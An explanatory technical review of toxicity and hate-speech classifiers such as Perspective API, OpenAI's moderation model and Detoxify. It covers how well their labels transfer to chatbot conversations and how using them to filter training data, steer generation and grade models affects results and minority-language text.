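Other harms seldom appear in platform logs. A chatbot can give a parent the wrong dose for a child, write code with a security hole, invent a court case or encourage someone's delusion. Platforms have rules against some false medical claims, but these mostly concern claims made to the public. The reply "Yes, you can take those two together" is safe or dangerous depending on which drugs the user named earlier in the conversation. A toxicity classifier would probably score it near zero either way, because it is polite.

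Even self-harm, which platforms do moderate, was hard to find in public datasets. Markov and colleagues had to generate their first examples with GPT-3, using templates that varied the narrator, the setting and the type of text. In OpenAI's sample of users' prompts, 0.04% included self-harm.

### When the conversation changes the meaning

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) tested how well a classifier trained on the Wikipedia toxicity ratings worked on conversation. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Their BERT classifier scored 83.3 out of 100 on Wikipedia comments.

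The researchers then asked crowdworkers to write messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. They mixed these with nine times as many harmless lines of small talk, and the classifier's F1 fell to 68.1. The classifier caught 59% of the offensive messages in the first batch, compared with 82% of the offensive Wikipedia comments.

Next, crowdworkers tried to fool the classifier. They earned a point when it let through a message they considered offensive, and had two tries at each of five points. They averaged 4.56 points. The researchers added the successful messages to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the exercise twice. The average fell to 2.56 and then to 1.6.

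| Training data | F1 on Wikipedia comments | F1 on messages written on request | F1 on messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Wikipedia and messages written on request | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Wikipedia and messages written to fool a classifier | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The first classifier scored zero because the researchers kept only messages that it had passed. The 68.1 is therefore the better measure of how well the Wikipedia labels transfer. The messages that the classifier missed contained much less swearing and more negation and figurative language. Training on them improved detection of subtle abuse but lowered the score on Wikipedia comments by about five points.

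In a final round, crowdworkers saw part of a conversation and wrote the next message. They averaged 2.89 points against the retrained classifier, because the conversation let them suggest something offensive without writing it. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

Giving the classifier the conversation raised its F1 on these messages from 56.8 to 60.5. A version that also marked which words came from the last message improved more, from 59.0 to 66.4. A simpler model that averaged all the words together got worse, from 37.1 to 23.6. People wrote every message in these tests, so the results show the effect of moving from comments to conversation but not the effect of having an AI author.

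Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to accept the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input. They want the tool to report when that information is missing instead of scoring the text as if context didn't matter. They acknowledge that this would be worse for privacy, since the tool would have to handle more personal data.

### From public text to chatbot traffic

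OpenAI could test the same problem on the traffic its classifier had to monitor. Markov and colleagues first trained a version on about 90,000 public texts from academic datasets and the web. They then added 69,000 synthetic examples, and then 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the proportion of positive examples in the test data.

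| Training data | Hate | Sexual content involving minors | Graphic violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public texts | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Public and synthetic texts | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Public, synthetic and OpenAI texts | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

The last row has the most training data, which may explain some of the gain. But for hate and self-harm, the OpenAI texts helped far more than a slightly larger number of synthetic ones. Different definitions can't explain the whole gap either, because OpenAI's own annotators had labelled the web texts. The traffic was also usually longer than the public texts and often contained several worked examples before the request.

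Writing habits on a platform can affect a classifier trained on its posts. For example, an early version of one classifier gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. Chatbots often use the same character to mark headings, so that version could have scored an answer with headings as more hateful than one without them.

Markov and colleagues also tried to make the model ignore such differences, using 100,000 unlabelled texts from OpenAI's traffic. They trained a second component, a critic, to give public texts and OpenAI texts different scores. The classifier then minimised

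classification loss + 0.01 × |average critic score on public texts − average critic score on OpenAI texts|

The critic is trained to widen the gap, while the classifier is trained to represent both kinds of text so that the critic can't separate them. With only public labels, this method raised the self-harm score from 0.06 to 0.28. Once the training data included labelled OpenAI texts, the method added only about 0.01 for self-harm and lowered the score for hate. It is therefore most useful to a developer who has plenty of chatbot text but no labels for it yet.

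Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 real requests to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, for *ToxicChat* and found 7.1% of them toxic. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective had a precision of 90.9% but caught only 2.7% of the toxic requests. Many of these were politely worded instructions, and some were jailbreaks, which try to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules.

Perspective's scores were more useful than this suggests, because their ranking of requests carried over much better than the threshold did. To save work, the researchers had used Perspective to set aside requests that scored below about 0.04. This removed 61% of the requests in the first stage of collection, and in a trial it missed only one of 48 toxic requests. By a rough calculation, fewer than a fifth of the requests above that cutoff would be toxic, which is too few for automatic blocking but enough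 for choosing what people should read.

To compare training data, Lin and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa model on different datasets and tested each version on their requests:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| ConvAbuse, abuse in conversations with earlier chatbots | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| Six older datasets together | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
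| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

The ToxicChat version had an advantage because the same people labelled its training and test data. Even so, the version trained on earlier chatbot conversations did much better than the one trained on comments.

These labels describe what users asked for, not what the chatbot wrote. A model given only the chatbot's replies still reached an F1 of 63.3, perhaps because a refusal indicates what the request was like. This score doesn't show that the model could recognise a harmful reply.

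### Hate speech written by language models

More recent studies test classifiers on text that AI systems did write. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups of people, with and without jailbreaks. Researchers labelled the 7,838 usable texts by hand. The study then compared eight classifiers on these texts and on human comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The table gives F1, here averaged over the hateful and harmless classes:

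| Classifier | GPT-3.5's text | GPT-4's text | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| TweetHate, trained on tweets | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Detoxify, trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |

All eight classifiers did better on GPT-3.5's text than on human comments. This supports reusing labels from posts, at least for hate speech. However, about 91% of the hateful AI texts came from jailbroken models, which may write more blatant abuse than people do. The human comments also had different labellers from the AI texts, so the scores don't isolate the effect of who wrote the text.

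GPT-4's texts were harder to classify because it swore in friendly statements too. Of its harmless texts, 53% contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. A classifier that has learned from comments to associate swearing with abuse is likely to make this mistake when a chatbot adopts a chatty style. TweetHate did much better on GPT-4's texts, so training on social media doesn't always lead to this failure.

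*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with newer systems, including a later OpenAI moderation model. On the original AI texts, TweetHate had an F1 of 0.844 and the newer OpenAI model 0.838. On GPT-4's texts alone, TweetHate scored 0.746 and the OpenAI model 0.658. Both did worse on human comments, scoring 0.663 and 0.520 respectively. These figures appear to measure F1 for hateful texts only, so they aren't directly comparable with Shen and colleagues'.

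Becker and colleagues also generated new texts with nine language models. OpenAI's newer model did best on these texts, but the researchers suspect it benefited because another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, had supplied almost all the labels. When they checked 900 of the labels by hand, they disagreed with 12%, mostly because GPT-5-mini had labeled harmless text as hateful.

GPT-5-nano (a small model from 2025), GPT-4 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced no hateful texts in this test, though the two jailbreaks were old and a better one might have worked. F1 for hateful texts is of little use when there are none, because a single false alarm makes it zero. For such models, a developer would learn more from how often the classifier blocks harmless replies, and would need a separate set of harmful replies to measure recall.

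A threshold that suits AI text may also fail on posts. Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each classifier the highest F1. Perspective then flagged 595 texts about gay people, but only 87 of them were hateful. The flagged texts were presumably human comments, because the study had generated only 486 texts for each group. The researchers attribute this to their thresholds because the problem disappeared when they reran the analysis on the original study's results.

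These tests cover hate speech, and the earlier ones cover toxicity and OpenAI's five broad categories. None measures whether a classifier trained on posts would detect a wrong drug dose or an invented court case.

### Mixing posts with chatbot data

A defender of platform data could answer that invented examples are a poor substitute for what people write when they mean it, and the experiments partly support this. Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers often fell back on swearing when asked to write something offensive, and a classifier trained on their messages did badly on subtler abuse. Markov and colleagues found that adding twice as much noisy synthetic text as they had labelled data made their classifier worse.

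Platforms also have many examples of content that is rare in chatbot traffic. Hateful threats appeared in 0.017% of OpenAI's sampled prompts, or about one in 6,000. A large social network's log could supply thousands of threats, with current slang and the misspellings people use to avoid filters.

Local language matters too. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a small classifier for Singapore that handles English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. It beat several commercial and open systems across 17 benchmarks. They credit high-quality local data and multilingual embeddings, which represent the meaning of text as numbers, though the overall result doesn't show how much each contributed.

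Synthetic examples are still useful for contrasts that a moderation log may not contain. Markov and colleagues filled the same insulting templates with groups of people and with objects such as "black blanket", to teach the classifier that neither the word "black" nor an insult is enough by itself to make a text hateful. These 69,000 synthetic texts raised the score for hate from 0.42 to 0.55.

It is less clear whether human posts still help once a developer has enough labelled chatbot text. Markov and colleagues warn that academic datasets can then hurt performance, but their table has no result for training on OpenAI texts alone. In the ToxicChat experiment, training on six older datasets combined gave a lower F1 than training on only the one from earlier chatbots, so adding less relevant data can hurt performance. Neither experiment used a platform's enforcement log.

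A direct test would compare three classifiers. The first would be trained on, say, 20,000 labelled chatbot replies, the second on those replies plus 20,000 human posts with the platform's moderation labels, and the third on the replies plus the same posts relabelled under the chatbot's policy. Comparing the first and third would show whether the posts' language helps, and comparing the second and third would show whether the platform's labels hurt. The test set should contain only chatbot replies, with the requests that led to them.

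Relabelling also lets a developer use each post several times. Annotators could judge Ben's comment as an answer to a question about a ride time, as a translation, and as a line in a play. A language model could do some of this more cheaply, but its labels would need checking. On the original HateBench texts, GPT-5-mini's F1 against human labels was 0.959 for texts about Christians but only 0.761 for texts about black people.

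General models don't reproduce moderators' decisions reliably either. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits and compared its decisions with the moderators'. In the median subreddit, moderators had removed 83% of the comments GPT-3.5 chose to remove, but it caught only 39.8% of all the comments they had removed. An earlier version of the model had caught 63%, so a developer who relabels data with a model should record the model version as well as the policy version.

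Relabelled posts can cover insults, threats and quotations, but few of them contain the kind of advice people ask chatbots for. To find wrong doses, for example, a developer would have to collect chatbot replies to medical questions and pay pharmacists or doctors to check them.

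## What happens when these labels train, filter and grade language models

Classifier errors matter more once a developer uses the scores in developing a language model. Most published evidence on how this changes the model involves Perspective or other classifiers trained on the same crowd ratings. None of the experiments below used a platform's enforcement log, so they show the effect of similar labels rather than of moderators' own decisions.

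In Hartmann and colleagues' survey of 241 papers on Perspective, 18 were critiques, and the researchers sorted the other 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for judging other classifiers | 83 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |

Researchers tested Perspective itself in the first group of papers. They used it as a measurement tool in the other 140, so its errors could affect those results.

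### RealToxicityPrompts

Many studies of toxic output use the same test, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Its prompts are the first halves of 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 sentences chosen from each quarter of Perspective's score range. Perspective then scored the prompts themselves, and about 22,000 scored above 0.5, the threshold for counting as toxic.

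A language model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and Perspective scores each continuation. The test's "toxicity probability" is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a toxicity probability of 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on the others.

The second figure doesn't mean that GPT-2 wrote something toxic half the time. If every continuation had the same chance *p* of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be

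1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵

This equals 48% when *p* is only about 2.6%. The true average would be higher if a few prompts produced most of the toxic text. Even 2.6% is a lot for a product. *GLaM* (2021), which tested a much larger model with the same prompts and classifier, says one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be a serious problem.

Three of the researchers checked Perspective's scores by hand and agreed with it on 88 of 100 web documents and 80 of 100 GPT-2 texts. These samples are too small to establish that Perspective does worse on AI text. The length limit on continuations also causes errors, because it can cut a word like "assume" down to "ass".

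### Filtering the training text

Google, DeepMind and Cohere have reported using Perspective or a similar pipeline to filter training text, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this filtering at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text, after removing documents that scored above a chosen Perspective threshold.

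They also tried filtering the output. The model wrote up to four continuations and stopped when a second classifier scored one below 0.01. If none scored that low, the filter returned the lowest-scoring one.

| Version of the model | Training documents kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
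| Training filter at 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter only | 100% | 5% | 31% |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 22% | 1% | 8% |

These results all rely on Perspective's scores, so part of the improvement might not have been real. To check, Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 samples per setting. The average ratings mostly rose and fell with Perspective's scores. The raters also found less toxicity after each kind of intervention, which is the best defence of filtering with an imperfect classifier.

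The strictest training filter, however, removed 78% of C4, although only 0.6% of the documents had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. It therefore removed about 130 documents for each one scored as likely to be toxic. A threshold of 0.2 would already have removed all the likely toxic documents. The additional documents removed by lowering the threshold to 0.05 were all scored as probably harmless, but removing them still reduced the toxicity of the output.

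Welbl and colleagues measured the damage using the model's average cross-entropy loss per token. With the strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on those most likely to be. Overall, the model did about as well as one trained on unfiltered text with less than a third as many parameters. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of this may come from having less training text. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents, the share the strictest filter kept, would test this.

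The output filter resulted in lower toxicity scores than the strictest training filter and needed no retraining of the language model. But it takes extra computation for every reply, and anyone who gets a copy of the model can switch the filter off.

### Text about and by minorities

Gehman and colleagues warned that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors and make models worse at handling it. Welbl and colleagues later found that filtering did harm a model's performance more on text about some groups than others. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups compared, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had handled best.

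The loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. The unfiltered model was already worse at African-American English, which appears in only 0.07% of C4 documents. A filter for English text may also treat other languages differently. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the Hindi word and drop the English one.

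*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four other ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, all based on the Civil Comments ratings. It measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss increase of 0.17 raises perplexity by about 19%. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text. On harmless tweets, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mention minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

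Another method, GeDi, uses a second, smaller language model to steer the first. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased the steering, the ratio rose to almost 400. Such extreme values are a poor measure of what a reader would notice, so the researchers also asked crowdworkers to compare each method's continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with ordinary GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations were worse in topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African-American English. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often with these prompts as with White-aligned ones.

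Xu and colleagues blame biases in the ratings, which teach a model to avoid both the dialect and the groups' names. Part of the general loss of quality may instead have occurred because the methods were trained on news comments but tested on tweets.

Output filters seem much fairer by the same measure. Welbl and colleagues found that theirs raised the loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 across the groups they tested. But they also proved that loss can't reveal much about this kind of filter. If a filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of *n* tokens can rise by at most

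−(1/*n*) ln ε

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of texts about female actors and nothing else. Then ε is 0.01, and the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.046 per token, even though the model has almost stopped writing about these women. To find out whether a filter is fair, a developer therefore has to count what it blocks.

### Steering with rated comments

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts steer a model away from toxic words as it writes. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) does this by comparing two extra language models, an "anti-expert" trained on about 160,000 Civil Comments that at least half the raters had called toxic, and an "expert" trained on 1.4 million that no rater had called toxic. These labels came from people, although Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods that took their labels from Perspective's scores.

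At each step, the original model gives every possible next token a probability *P*. DExperts changes it to a value proportional to

*P* × (*P*⁺ / *P*⁻)^α

where *P*⁺ is the expert's probability for the token and *P*⁻ is the anti-expert's. The researchers set α, the strength of the steering, to 2. One of their examples is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose the original model and the expert both give "her" and "his" a probability of 0.5, while the anti-expert gives "her" 0.6 and "his" 0.4. The formula multiplies "her" by about 0.69 and "his" by 1.56. After rescaling, the chance of "her" is 31%. Neither word is offensive, so a list of banned words couldn't have done this.

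On 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, DExperts reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability from 52% to 12.8%. The text became slightly less fluent, as measured by how predictable it was to a larger model. Human raters compared single continuations and judged the DExperts text less toxic than GPT-2's about 10% more often than the reverse. That gap is much smaller, but most single continuations from either model are harmless, so raters often had little difference to judge.

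DExperts did roughly as well as GeDi, the best of the earlier methods, after three minutes of training on only about 650 comments labelled toxic. It also reduced the toxicity probability of a version of GPT-3 from 51.5% to 11.1%, even though the researchers could reach that model only through OpenAI's service. DExperts may need tuning for each model, though. *UniDetox* (2025), which tests a newer method on three larger models, found that DExperts' results varied between them.

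A platform could easily find 650 removed comments in its enforcement log, but an anti-expert trained on them would learn from everything they contained. At 24sata, almost half of the blocked comments fell under the rule on advertising, spam and off-topic remarks, so an anti-expert trained on a sample of them would probably steer a model away from web addresses and sums of money as well as insults.

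### A classifier's score as a reward

A model rewarded during training for good classifier scores needs no extra help when it generates text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used this approach from the start of training, with a small model of 124 million parameters. The reward for each sentence was the negative of the probability, estimated by Detoxify, that it was toxic. Detoxify is an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data.

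The most successful method, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on whether its reward exceeds a threshold. The model learns to predict the text and markers in the usual way. When someone uses the model, the software starts the text with the "good" marker, so the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed this marker in training.

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of 4,096 samples by 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Dropping toxic documents came second on this measure but made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage, while conditional training made it slightly better. This makes sense because a model can learn grammar and facts from a sentence marked "bad", but not from one the filter removed. Welbl and colleagues' filtered model was also slightly less useful for recognising toxicity.

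Another method weighted each training sentence by *e*^(−*t*/β), where *t* is the sentence's toxicity score and β controls how sharply the weight falls as toxicity rises. If β is 0.5, a sentence with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.17 and one with a score of 0.02 gets 0.96. This reduced toxicity only slightly, perhaps because the model still learned, though less strongly, to imitate toxic sentences.

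Korbak and colleagues also tried ordinary training first, with conditional training only for the last half or tenth. Neither schedule worked as well as conditional training throughout. No version was safe from deliberate attack. When another language model searched for prompts that produced offensive replies, the replies' toxicity scores were still rising after ten rounds.

The 92% figure needs some caution because Detoxify supplied both the reward and the grades. If it wrongly scored a friendly sentence about a gay couple as toxic, the model would learn to put that sentence in the "bad" category and avoid writing it, which would improve its grade. The researchers did use the version of Detoxify trained on the competition data meant to reduce this bias. They also cite later work that used their method in a much larger system, Google's PaLM 2, and got good results with markers on only part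 of the training text.

### HELM and the rescored prompts

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, compares language models on many measures, including accuracy, bias and toxicity. In its toxicity test, each model continues the same 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts five times. The main result is the share of all continuations that Perspective scores as toxic, so one bad continuation counts for much less than in the original test.

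HELM scored each model's text when the model joined the benchmark and kept the result, although Jigsaw went on retraining Perspective. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent the same text from 37 models through Perspective again in April 2023. The scores of 13 models changed, and 24 models moved in the ranking:

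| Model | Share toxic, published | Share toxic, rescored | Rank, published | Rank, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 31 | 34 |
| Anthropic's model | 9.3% | 9.5% | 26 | 31 |

The third model fell three places although its score stayed the same. The least toxic models hardly moved, so a developer choosing among the best would have been little affected. But many of the others were within a percentage point of each other, and a small change in Perspective was enough to reorder them when HELM was only about six months old.

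The scores of the prompts themselves changed more. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. That is a 46% drop, slightly less than the 49% they report. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Of the 25,000 sentences originally in the highest quarter of the score range, only about 5,000 would still have belonged there.

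Many researchers score a new model's text with a newer version of Perspective but keep the old labels for the prompts. Their "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts that the newer version rates as mild, which makes the model look safer than it would if one version had scored everything.

Comparisons between methods are also less reliable when their outputs were scored at different times. The paper on UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, took the results for other methods from the DExperts paper instead of rescoring their text. UDDIA's average highest toxicity score was 33.2% when published and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later. When they rescored every method together, UDDIA did less well against the others than the published figures had suggested.

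Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of control sentences and score them whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model. This check would have caught the problem in HELM, but rescoring requires the old text and a working classifier, and researchers will lack the classifier once Perspective closes.

### When the same classifier filters and grades

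Results that rescoring has made comparable can still be wrong. Hartmann and colleagues argue that research on toxicity became circular. In their account, researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, then tested the resulting models against Perspective or against benchmarks it had labelled. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes was therefore marked correct for repeating them. Filtering with Perspective adds to the problem, because a test that also uses Perspective won't show what the filter removed.

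In one experiment, Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to select non-toxic web documents, trained GPT-2 further on them, then used Perspective again to sort the prompts and grade the output. The toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23%.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, and a developer trains it to avoid whatever a classifier flags. Of the 200 toxic texts, the classifier flags 140 and misses 60 polite but vicious ones. It also flags 100 harmless texts about gay people. If training removes 90% of each flagged kind and leaves the rest alone, the results are:

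| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 140 | 14 | −90% |
| Toxic but missed | 60 | 60 | None |
| Harmless but flagged | 100 | 10 | −90% |
| Toxic according to the classifier | 240 | 24 | −90% |
| Actually toxic | 200 | 74 | −63% |

The developer would report a 90% reduction in toxicity, but the actual reduction is smaller. The model has also almost stopped writing about gay people, which the classifier scores as an improvement.

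Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Pushing the score down further would therefore mostly remove harmless text. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5. Perspective also gave this model a higher toxicity probability after prompts in African-American English than after those in White-aligned English (22% against 14%), while human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both.

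The researchers had tried to avoid a loop by using a different classifier for their output filter. But they trained it on the Civil Comments ratings, so it had learned much the same definition of toxicity. They chose Perspective for the training filter because it was closest to what the test would measure.

Using the same classifier to select training data and grade output doesn't guarantee the best score, though. DExperts, which learned from human ratings, scored better than a version of GPT-2 trained on documents that Perspective had selected, even when Perspective was used for grading. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers. They haven't measured how much error builds up from one step to the next.

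### What has replaced Perspective

No single tool has replaced Perspective API. In its closure notice, Jigsaw tells users that the API inspired various tools, but doesn't name them. Hartmann and colleagues assess several alternatives, which differ in how much they inherit from Perspective.

Detoxify inherits the most. Its fixed version solves the problem of silent retraining, but it keeps the crowdworkers' idea of toxicity.

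OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts content into 13 categories defined by the company. OpenAI's annotators labelled much of the data for the earlier version that Markov and colleagues described, so that version didn't simply copy Jigsaw's labels. But users call the current version by a name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI can change the model, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

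Open guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let a developer replace Jigsaw's definition with a written policy, but their training labels may still affect how they apply it. The developer also has to record the policy's exact wording, because a small change to it can alter the scores, as retraining does. The same applies to general language models that researchers use as judges.

These newer tools can also create loops. Becker and colleagues suspected one when an OpenAI model labelled nearly all the texts in their test of another OpenAI model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible, or open classifiers whose scores researchers have checked against human judgements.

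A new grader may show how a Perspective filter affected an existing model, but it won't fix it. If the filter removed harmless text in African-American English from the training data, someone still has to train the model on that text.
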